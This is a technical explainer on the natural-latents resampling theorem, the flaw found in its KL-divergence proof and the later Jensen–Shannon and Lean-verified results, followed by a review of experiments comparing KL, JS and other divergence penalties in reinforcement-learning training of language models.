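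A latent with three small errors is a stochastic natural latent. The temperature qualifies, even though a fogged mirror doesn't reveal its exact value. A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter redundancy condition, under which each observable alone nearly determines the latent's value. The error for each observable is then the entropy H(Λ|X₁) or H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing that observable. In this example, whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror would be a deterministic latent.

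### What the September 2025 paper proves

The paper considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, given only that X₁ and X₂ are independent conditional on Bob's variable.

Their first theorem says that any mediator nearly determines any redundant variable. If Λ is the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable, the bound for two observables is

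H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂),

where I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the mediation error, is the information the observables share beyond what Λ explains. X₂ nearly reveals Λ′, so any large uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ would mean that X₂ carries information about Λ′ that Λ lacks. X₁ nearly reveals Λ′ too, so the observables would share that information, and mediation limits how much they can share. The original proof manipulates diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reproves the theorem with entropies.

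In the paper's worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records whether heads or tails had the majority in the first batch. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch settles its own majority, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore determines the majority to within 0.058 bits. (The true figure is about 0.04. The paper's simpler formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12.)

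The second theorem says that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. If it is natural, the first theorem applies with Bob's latent as the mediator. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Both directions tolerate small errors.

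KL suits these proofs because its first argument is always P. For example, one of the paper's rules combines several approximate factorizations of P into a new one whose error is at most the sum of theirs. Its proof uses the chain rule to split every error into one term per variable, all averaged under the same P. No step needs a triangle inequality, but one becomes necessary when a proof replaces P with another distribution and then bounds the new distribution's errors.

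### The resampling claim

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own in August. The proof first redrew the latent from one observable, which makes one redundancy error exactly zero. It then improved the redrawn latent as far as possible without worsening any of its errors, and merged the values that gave the same predictions.

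Suppose someone records the mirror, discards the temperature, and draws a new value Γ from P(Λ|X₁). The joint distribution of the observables and Γ is then Q. Redundancy through X₁ holds perfectly, because Γ depends on nothing else. To test redundancy through X₂, one has to compare Q with

R = P(X₁,X₂) Q(Λ|X₂),

where Q(Λ|X₂) is the average of P(Λ|X₁) over the values of X₁ that are consistent with X₂. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed that if KL(P‖Q) and KL(P‖S) are both at most ε, then KL(Q‖R) is at most 9ε. (They redrew from X₂, which only exchanges the labels.) Their argument had three steps.

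1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a blank symbol. Every error shrinks by the factor p. A counterexample with large errors would therefore yield one with tiny errors, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. When KL is tiny, treat it as twice the squared Hellinger distance. Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, so its square is Σ(√P − √Q)².
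3. Go from one end of the comparison to the other in three hops, each of length at most √(ε/2). The triangle inequality limits the whole trip to 3√(ε/2), and doubling the square of that gives 9ε.

A numerical search seemed to support the result. The largest ratio it found between the new error and the sum of the two old ones was about 4, just under the theorem's bound of 4.5.

### The invalid step

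Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof hoping to improve the constant, but found that the second step fails and reported this in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Twice the squared Hellinger distance approximates KL only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome that matters. Adding a blank symbol multiplies both probabilities by p, so it doesn't bring their ratio any closer to 1.

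For instance, suppose one distribution assigns probability z to a value of the latent, the other assigns it z/100, and both put the remaining probability on the blank. For small z, KL is about 3.6z and twice the squared Hellinger distance is about 1.6z, so their ratio does not approach 1 as the errors shrink.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the redrawn latent's error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. Gillen spent a full day looking for a numerical mistake before believing it. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and dismissed them as rounding errors. Nearly all the probability in these cases sits on one outcome, which makes ordinary computer arithmetic unreliable, so Gillen and Harwood used software for exact algebra. Wentworth and Lorell then adjusted the example, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and found that the ratio between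 the new error and the larger original error rises without limit as one parameter grows. Wentworth put the chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at more than 80%.

### Cracked parts

A simpler case than theirs has the same unbounded ratio. Suppose a small share s of machine parts are cracked, and half of the cracked parts fail, while no others do. X₁ records whether a part is cracked, X₂ records whether it fails, and Λ is a copy of X₂. The mediation error and the redundancy error through X₂ are both zero. The redundancy error through X₁ is s ln 2, because knowing that a part is cracked leaves ln 2 nats of uncertainty about whether it fails, and only a share s of parts are cracked.

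Now redraw the latent from X₁. For an uncracked part Γ always records "no failure", and for a cracked part a new coin toss decides. Consider a cracked part that survives but for which Γ records a failure. This combination has probability s/4 under Q. Someone who knows about the crack gives the recorded failure a probability of one half, while someone who knows only that the part survived gives it about s/4. The log ratio is ln(2/s), which has no upper limit as cracks become rarer. Adding the other outcomes gives

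KL(Q‖R) ≈ (s/4)(ln(1/s) + 1).

| Share of parts cracked | KL error before redrawing | KL error after | Ratio under KL | Ratio under JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹² | 10.3 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹⁹ | 83 | 0.90 |

The mediation error rises from zero to the same values, because Γ and X₂ are interchangeable given X₁. The ratio under KL exceeds 9 only when fewer than about one part in 25 billion is cracked, so a numerical search could easily miss this kind of failure. The August theorem assumes that every combination has positive probability. This example has some zeros, but replacing them with small enough positive numbers changes the ratios by an arbitrarily small amount.

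The theorem's assumptions concern KL(P‖Q) and KL(P‖S), which are averages under P. Under P, a cracked part that survives never has a latent that records failure, so these two errors give no information about how well R predicts that combination. The conclusion concerns KL(Q‖R), which is an average under Q, where the combination occurs for a quarter of all cracked parts. Bounding KL(Q‖R) by going through P would have to start from KL(Q‖P), which is infinite here even though KL(P‖Q) is tiny.

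### What survives under KL

During the attempted repair, Wentworth and Lorell, with some help from a language model, proved a related inequality that keeps P in the first argument:

KL(P‖R) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + KL(P‖S).

Under Q, the latent depends only on X₁, and under S, it depends only on X₂. R comes from imposing the first condition and then the second. So the error from imposing both in turn, measured from P, is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each separately.

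The proof has two steps. The first is an equality,

KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖S) + KL(S‖R).

For each outcome, log(P/R) = log(P/S) + log(S/R). The term log(S/R) depends only on X₂ and Λ, because S and R share the factor P(X₁,X₂) and differ only in how Λ depends on X₂. P and S give X₂ and Λ the same joint distribution, so the average of log(S/R) under P equals its average under S, which is KL(S‖R). Averaging both sides of the first equation under P therefore gives KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖S) + KL(S‖R). This is an instance of the Pythagorean equality, with S as the best fit to P among distributions in which Λ depends only on X₂.

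The second step shows that KL(S‖R) ≤ KL(P‖Q). Erasing X₁ from a draw from P and redrawing it from P(X₁|X₂) gives a draw from S. The same operation turns Q into R. The inequality follows because processing two distributions in the same way never increases the KL between them.

For the cracked parts, KL(P‖R) is about 0.60s, and the bound is 0.69s. But this inequality can't replace the resampling claim, because later steps of the larger proof use the redrawn latent, whose joint distribution is Q, and so require a bound on KL(Q‖R). Wentworth and Lorell also hoped that errors would add in this way for arbitrary factorizations, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version.

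### The proof under Jensen–Shannon

In October 2025 Lorell proved the resampling theorem with JS in place of KL. Let ε₁ = JS(P,Q), ε₂ = JS(P,S) and ε_med = JS(P,M). After redrawing the latent from X₁, its redundancy error through X₁ is zero, and the other two errors satisfy

redundancy error through X₂ ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²,

mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

Write δ for the square root of JS, which is a metric. The redundancy error to be bounded is JS(Q,R), and the triangle inequality gives

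δ(Q,R) ≤ δ(Q,P) + δ(P,S) + δ(S,R).

The first two terms are √ε₁ and √ε₂. The third is at most √ε₁, because the operation that turned P into S and Q into R cannot increase JS either. Squaring the sum gives the first bound. The first term, δ(Q,P), has no usable counterpart under KL. Under JS, symmetry makes it equal to δ(P,Q), which the assumptions limit.

For mediation, let M′ be the distribution in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given the redrawn latent, built from Q in the way that M is built from P. The triangle inequality enters again:

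δ(Q,M′) ≤ δ(Q,P) + δ(P,M) + δ(M,M′).

The last term is at most √ε₁ for a similar reason. Redrawing the latent from X₁ leaves the joint distribution of X₁ and the latent unchanged, so erasing X₁ and redrawing it from P(X₁|Λ) turns P into M and Q into M′.

Since (2a + b)² is at most 5(a² + b²), both new errors are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). For the cracked parts, ε₁ is 0.216s and the other two original errors are zero, so the theorem limits each new error to 0.863s. Both are actually about 0.195s, so redrawing reduces the largest of the three errors by about 10%, however rare the cracks are.

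The proof uses only the two properties of δ that make errors add in causal abstraction. Total variation (TV) has both properties, so it also gives a resampling theorem. If t₁ and t₂ are the two original redundancy errors in TV, the new error is at most 2t₁ + t₂. The square root of squared Hellinger distance is also a metric, and the August argument was already a valid proof for squared Hellinger. When ε₁ and ε₂ both equal ε, Lorell's first bound is 9ε, with the same factor of 9 that the August post claimed for KL.

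### What the change of measure gives up

The JS theorem holds partly because JS is less sensitive to the outcomes that broke the KL version. When one in a trillion parts is cracked, predicting Γ from X₂ instead of X₁ gives an average KL error of 7.2 nats per cracked part. The JS error per cracked part is only 0.195, and it would stay there if cracks became even rarer. A researcher who wants two agents to agree on ordinary concepts may not care about such cases, but one who studies rare disasters might prefer KL because it is more sensitive to them.

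JS also changes what the errors mean. Under KL, a deterministic redundancy error is an entropy, so if a million bits of the latent remain uncertain given X₁, the error is a million bits. The corresponding JS error can't exceed ln 2 nats, or one bit. The September paper's rules for combining diagrams rely on the chain rule, which JS lacks, so moving the theory to JS would require new proofs or weaker bounds. JS can be interpreted as the score in Rischel and Weichwald's guessing game, but Lorell still found it "somewhat ad-hoc" compared with KL and was not sure whether to switch the rest of the theory to it.

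Wentworth and Lorell had also considered keeping KL but summing out the latent first, so that only predictions about the observables were compared. Commenters objected that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, and that a latent could have a small error by this measure while explaining the observables badly at particular values of the latent. This would be a problem for an agent that learns the latent's value and then makes predictions.

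Switching from KL to JS also doesn't remove every difficulty with rare events. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents whose predictions about the observables are very close in KL but differ by a rare extra component. One agent's natural latent is empty, while the other's contains a million bits. Distributions that are close in KL are also close in JS, so the example works under JS too. The paper's translation theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that Alice and Bob make identical predictions.

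### The larger conjecture under KL

The failed resampling step left the bounty conjecture without a proof. It also weakened the motivation for the September paper, though not its theorems. In a post introducing the paper, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the August result let them work with deterministic latents without losing generality. They later added a notice that the proof was flawed.

Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof under KL. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood pointed out two deterministic latents that exist for any pair of observables. One copies an observable, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂) or H(X₂|X₁), depending on which one it copies. The other is a constant, and its only error is a mediation error equal to the observables' mutual information. The error of the best deterministic latent is therefore at most the smallest of these three quantities.

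Proving the conjecture this way required showing that no stochastic latent could have much less error than the smallest of the three quantities. A reader gave a counterexample in which the two observables are strings of 2k random bits, with the first k bits identical in both strings and the rest independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, but each of the three quantities equals k bits.

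Harwood and Gillen reported numerical evidence instead in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). For pairs of binary observables, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic latent's. For observables with three values each, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. People had already drawn wrong conclusions about resampling from searches of this kind, and this search also missed the worst case, since a later proof showed that the constant must be at least 1.948.

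Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Both errors are measured with KL divergence, as in the original conjecture. Lorell worked with language models for about a month to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture by hand and confirmed that the proof establishes it. Later Lean proofs reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another, written mainly with GPT-5.6, covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

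The theorem that resampling was supposed to prove therefore holds under KL, even though resampling itself fails under KL. The constant is still far from the 9 originally claimed, and the proof gives little insight into why the result is true. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose and is looking for a simpler one that constructs the deterministic latent explicitly.

The theorem concerns the sum of the three errors. A stronger version is false: there isn't always a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than the stochastic latent's and whose redundancy errors are larger by at most a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a noisy copy of it, and let the stochastic latent reveal X₁ with a small probability λ and otherwise stay blank. A constant latent fails because its mediation error is slightly larger than the stochastic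 latent's. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error at least 1/λ times as large as the stochastic latent's, and λ can be arbitrarily small.

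## Experiments that swap the divergence in reward training

The formulas for the best penalized model apply only if training reaches it. Real runs stop early, estimate the penalty from a few sampled answers, and often apply it to only some of the problems. The ranking of divergences in experiments can therefore differ from the theoretical ranking, and results also vary between experiments.

### Two early results

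In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as training moves it away from its reference. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its scores, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the large reward model. The true reward, meaning the large model's score, followed d(a − b d) under best-of-n sampling and d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and a and b depend on the proxy.

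Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, true reward rises and then falls as KL grows. It returns to its starting level at four times the peak KL under best-of-n and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the true reward, and its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings. They varied the strength of the KL penalty but did not compare KL with other divergences.

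In 2023, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues compared divergences using f-DPO, which extends DPO to other f-divergences. Reverse KL gave the highest reward and the least varied answers. Forward KL gave more variety but less reward, and Jensen-Shannon divergence gave nearly as much reward as reverse KL with more varied answers. Later work on models that learn from their own answers only partly reproduces this trade-off. Forward KL sometimes beats reverse KL on both accuracy and variety, and sometimes does worse even when the model gets many attempts.

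### Replaying the original model's answers

Most of the later experiments use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@16, because the model becomes more reliable on some problems and stops finding solutions to others.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL for this loss and propose using forward KL or JS instead. The original model first answers every training problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for one of the models) count as mastered, and the rest are for exploration. The original model then tries each mastered problem once more. If the new answer is correct, it is stored; if not, the problem leaves the mastered set. During training, the model learns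 from the reward alone on exploration problems and from the penalty alone on mastered ones. The penalty compares the model being trained with the original model on the stored answer.

The original model wrote the stored answers, so averaging over them estimates forward KL. Minimizing it amounts to ordinary supervised training on old correct answers, known as experience replay. Keeping only correct answers slightly changes the target, which becomes the original model with its mistakes removed. The JS version also needs the original model's probability for each stored answer. A developer can compute these probabilities once beforehand, so the original model doesn't have to run during training.

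Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL, using problems from the Bird dataset. Spider is another SQL dataset. The last column averages multi-attempt accuracy on six maths tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
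| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL, stored answers | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS, stored answers | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, reverse KL preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did. On maths, which was outside the training data, reverse KL lost 12 points while forward KL and JS lost almost nothing. Forward KL and JS had a smaller advantage when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on maths. Its multi-attempt accuracy rose under every method, from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with JS.

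This comparison changes more than the divergence. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to every problem, using answers the model had just written during training. It also followed the standard GRPO implementation. Zhang and Ba showed that this implementation's usual estimator has, on average, the gradient of forward KL on each token. If Li and colleagues kept that estimator, their "reverse KL" run in effect penalized forward KL, in contexts that the model itself wrote.

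Another set of runs by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of KL's direction. They tried three α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, using the same stored answers and coefficient as for forward KL. Increasing α from 0.2 to 0.8 raised Spider pass@16 from 80.1% to 83.6%, but the maths average only from 57.9% to 58.8%. Even at α = 0.2, near the reverse-KL end, the maths average was more than 9 points above that of the ordinary reverse-KL run. Most of the protection for maths therefore seems to come from replaying old answers and leaving mastered problems out of the reward, while the direction of KL matters less.

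The amount of replay matters too. When training used all 8,958 problems for both exploration and replay, the JS model reached a pass@16 of 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, the highest scores among the trained Llama models. But its single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO.

Li and colleagues also built a model that wrote SQL in five styles and trained it further. With reverse KL, most of its answers ended up in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the optimum under either direction keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so the collapse must come from small differences in how often each style succeeds or from drift during training.

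### Late collapse under KL and JS

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, October 2026) reports a less favourable result for JS. The group, which is not the one that proposed chi-squared preference optimization, trained Qwen and Phi models with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a JS penalty. Under all five, accuracy on AIME26, a set of competition maths problems, improved for a while and then fell abruptly.

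Huang and colleagues explain the fall in terms of strategies, which are groups of answers that a small training update makes more or less likely together. In their tests, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training without a penalty concentrates nearly all the probability for each problem on one strategy. They then argue that good accuracy requires more strategies than such a model retains. This step is less convincing, because a model could answer well with one reliable method for each problem. One exception in their own runs was GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which concentration did not have to cause a collapse. They attribute this to the test having only four possible answers.

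Their theorem about penalties treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times a divergence from the original mix of strategies. Let Δ be the gap between the best and second-best strategies' rewards. For any share below 100%, the best strategy gets at least that share once Δ/β is large enough. This holds for reverse KL, forward KL and JS.

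The proof follows from the formulas for the optimum, but the thresholds differ widely. Suppose the best strategy starts with 25% of the probability and each of the others earns Δ less.

| Penalty | Δ/β at which the best strategy reaches 99% | Its share when Δ/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 5.7 | 98.0% |
| Forward KL | 75 | 86% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.1 | 99.997% |

Solving the paper's formula for the JS optimum exactly gives a threshold of 2.1 in this example, so JS has a lower threshold than reverse KL at the same β. The paper's own threshold for JS is 69, which makes JS look about as resistant as forward KL, but that value is sufficient and far from necessary. If the rewards are success rates, a ratio of 5 could mean that one method works 90% of the time, the others work 85%, and β is 0.01.

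The remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to write four short hints for each training problem, each naming a different method. The model in training attempts the problem with each hint, and a regularizer keeps the four methods growing at similar rates. For each method, the regularizer takes the average log-probability of the correct answers and subtracts the original model's value. A softmax turns the four differences into a probability distribution, and the penalty is the KL from the uniform distribution to this one. If one method has gained 3 nats and the others 1 nat each, the softmax values are 71% and about 10% each, so training pushes the first method down and the others up. If all four gain equally, the penalty is zero. This is a forward KL because the uniform distribution is fixed and comes first, but it is applied to four methods instead of every possible answer.

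The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four attempts.

| Method | AIME26 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with KL | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
| GRPO with JS | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% | 44.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

Neither penalty made much difference except on GPQA. An AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Mesh Learning gained 13.4 points on AIME26, which is harder to attribute to chance, and it also led on the other tests and on a second Qwen model. Hints without the regularizer brought little or no improvement, so Huang and colleagues credit the balancing, though their comparisons do not include the regularizer without hints.

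### Whether the two findings conflict

Li and colleagues mainly report lost variety and forgotten skills, while Huang and colleagues report a sudden drop in ordinary accuracy. Training with a method could slow the loss of variety and skills for hundreds of steps and still lead to a drop in accuracy later.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' batch and dataset sizes imply about 210 updates for the SQL runs and between 290 and 440 for the maths runs. The maths runs also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the rate in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Some of Li and colleagues' curves were still falling at the end of training, including multi-attempt accuracy on Spider with reverse KL, which declined gradually throughout.

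The theorem also doesn't describe the replay method, because it assumes a reward and a penalty on the same problem, where a large enough reward gap can overwhelm the penalty. Li and colleagues apply only the penalty to mastered problems, so there is no reward gap to overwhelm it, and only the reward to exploration problems, where no penalty protects variety. Updates on one kind of problem still affect the other because the same network answers both, but the theorem gives no threshold for that effect.

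Huang and colleagues credit their JS penalty to Li and colleagues. The collapse is evidence against replay with JS if Huang's group also adopted the stored answers and the division of problems, but it is weak evidence about replay if they applied JS to every problem. Either way, their language-model runs did not include forward KL, which is by far the most resistant of the three divergences in the theorem's setting.

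The results are therefore compatible. Replay preserved old skills over a few hundred updates, and ordinary KL and JS penalties did not prevent collapse in longer or faster training. A direct test would continue the replay runs, with both forward KL and JS, past the point where the unpenalized runs collapse.

### Studies that favour one direction

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* includes a comparison that favours reverse KL. In its method, FRPO, the penalty for each token includes the log ratios of that token and all later ones, because an early token changes the contexts in which later tokens are generated. The pass@16 results below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same type of estimator for both KL directions.

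| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL, adjusted | Reverse KL, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| AIME24 | 22.3% | 32.2% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| AIME25 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| AMC23 | 70.6% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 47.8% |

Without the adjustment, reverse KL led on five of the six tests. The adjustment subtracts an average KL for the remaining tokens so that the penalty does not push every token the same way. It lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by more than 16 points, a larger change than the original gap between the two directions. The results still favor reverse KL overall, but the size of its advantage clearly depends on details of the estimator.

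The paper suggests that forward KL keeps the model's output more random than is useful for maths. The conflict with Li and colleagues may also be due to the source of the samples. FRPO estimates forward KL from text that the trained model writes, and corrects for this by weighting each token by π_ref/π. If the original model would choose a continuation 20% of the time and the trained model chooses it 0.1% of the time, the continuation has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, and gets a weight of 200 when it does. The penalty is therefore absent most of the time and very large on rare occasions. Stored answers from the original model avoid this problem because they contain the continuation at its original frequency.

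A second study, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), uses reverse KL, though it might seem to support forward KL because the researchers call their penalties "forward". The trained model comes first in the formula, which makes the penalties reverse KL. They penalize divergence from both the original model π₀ and the latest version of the policy, π_t. Together these equal one reverse-KL penalty toward a blend of the two, proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α), where α is now the weight on the original model. The researchers compared their method with standard PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm) on a task that rewards helpful answers, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge.

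| Method | Average reward | Wins against the original model | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two penalties | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two penalties with PPO's usual clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

All three rows use reverse KL, so this comparison tests the choice of reference, not the direction. Part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty. If π_t stops changing, the blended formula reduces to the ordinary optimum with coefficient αβ instead of β. He and colleagues also report higher reward at the same KL, which a weaker penalty alone would not explain. Gao's experiments are a reason for caution about that result, since a penalty can improve the trade-off between proxy reward and KL without improving true quality, so the judge's preferences are better evidence.

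In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use forward KL to preserve rare but useful words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They found that GRPO gradually eliminates these words, and that a general bonus for randomness also boosts irrelevant words and makes training collapse sooner. Their method, Lp-Reg, copies the model's next-token distribution, removes tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability, and rescales the rest. It penalizes the KL from this filtered copy to the model, but only at positions where a wrong answer contained a rare token that survived the filter.

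Only forward KL is usable here, because the filtered copy gives the removed tokens zero probability, which would make reverse KL infinite. When the copy comes from the current model, the forward KL is −log of the share of probability that survives the filter, and reducing it moves probability from the removed tokens to the others. Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% on five maths tests with Qwen3-14B-Base, 2.66 points above earlier methods, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps. These are good results for protecting rare tokens, but they are little guide to the RLHF penalty because Lp-Reg's penalty doesn't involve the original model.

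Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They argue that GRPO implicitly minimizes the reverse KL to a target that contains only the highest-reward answer, but forward KL would have the same optimum with that target. Their method, DMPO, also changes the target, so that each answer in a sampled group has a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. It then matches the model's length-adjusted preferences to those probabilities using squared error instead of forward KL, because forward KL can produce extremely large gradients. On hard optimization puzzles such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This supports using a target with several good answers, but doesn't show that forward KL was responsible for the improvement.

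### Training a model to produce a chosen mix

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) compares the divergences in a different role, as the source of a reward that trains a model to produce a chosen mix of answer categories, such as equal numbers of solutions in five languages. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program counts the answers in each category. Each answer's reward depends on how over- or under-represented its category is. The reward is minus the derivative of the divergence with respect to that category's frequency, up to a constant.

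Suppose a category should make up a fifth of the answers but accounts for 1 or 12 of the 16 answers in a group. The last column is for a category that should never appear but appears once.

| Objective | Target 20%, appears in 1 of 16 | Target 20%, appears in 12 of 16 | Target zero, appears in 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | +0.14 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Forward KL | +2.20 | −0.73 | −1.00 |
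| Reverse KL | +1.16 | −1.32 | minus infinity |
| Jensen–Shannon | +0.37 | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Squared error barely discourages a forbidden category once it is rare. This fits the experiments, where KL and JS objectives came closer than squared error to uneven targets. For reverse KL, Kulkarni and colleagues had to replace the zeros in the target with small positive numbers. None of the rewards can directly bring back a category that is missing from the group, because the group contains no answer from that category to reward.

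All the runs used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In one task, the model picked one of five correct answers, such as the name of an ocean. Kulkarni and colleagues ran every combination of objective, target and prompt type with three random seeds, and scored each of these 48 runs by all four measures so that no objective was judged only by its own. The maths and programming tasks added a reward for correctness, with four different weights. Training for correctness alone moved the model towards Chinese on one set of maths problems and Spanish on another, although it had started with a roughly even mix of five languages.

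### Total variation and Wasserstein penalties

Few language-model experiments use TV or Wasserstein penalties, and none of the comparisons above includes one. Much of the reason is mathematical. f-DPO cannot use plain TV because TV's derivative can't be inverted. In the category task, a TV reward would be +½ for every under-represented category and −½ for every over-represented one, regardless of how far the mix was from its target. This might work with large groups, but the reward would keep flipping between the two values near the target.

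A Wasserstein penalty on next-token distributions needs a distance between every pair of tokens, or about five billion distances for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Computing the penalty exactly also requires solving a transport problem at each position in the text. Developers could approximate both the distances and the solutions to the transport problems. The potential benefit is that replacing a word with a synonym would count as a small change, whereas KL treats it like any other substitution.

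### Matching the strength of two penalties

The strength of a penalty depends on the divergence as well as the coefficient. When two distributions are nearly equal, JS is about a quarter of KL in either direction. Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.2 for JS and 0.01 for both KL directions, so near the start of training their JS penalty was about five times as strong as their forward-KL penalty. When they lowered the JS coefficient to 0.01, pass@16 on Bird with JS fell from 72.4% to 68.1%, below reverse KL's 71.8%. They also tested several coefficients for reverse KL and found that values above 0.02 held back learning.

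Multiplying JS by four doesn't solve the problem, because the two penalties change differently as the models move apart. With one stored answer per problem, forward KL pushes that answer's log-probability up with a constant force, 0.01 at Li and colleagues' setting. The JS force at their setting is 0.023 when the answer has fallen to 30% of its original probability, but only 0.004 when it has fallen to 1%. If the answer has become likelier than it originally was, JS pushes it back down, while forward KL keeps pushing it up. For answers the model has nearly forgotten, the ones replay is meant to recover, the JS force is therefore weaker than forward KL's.

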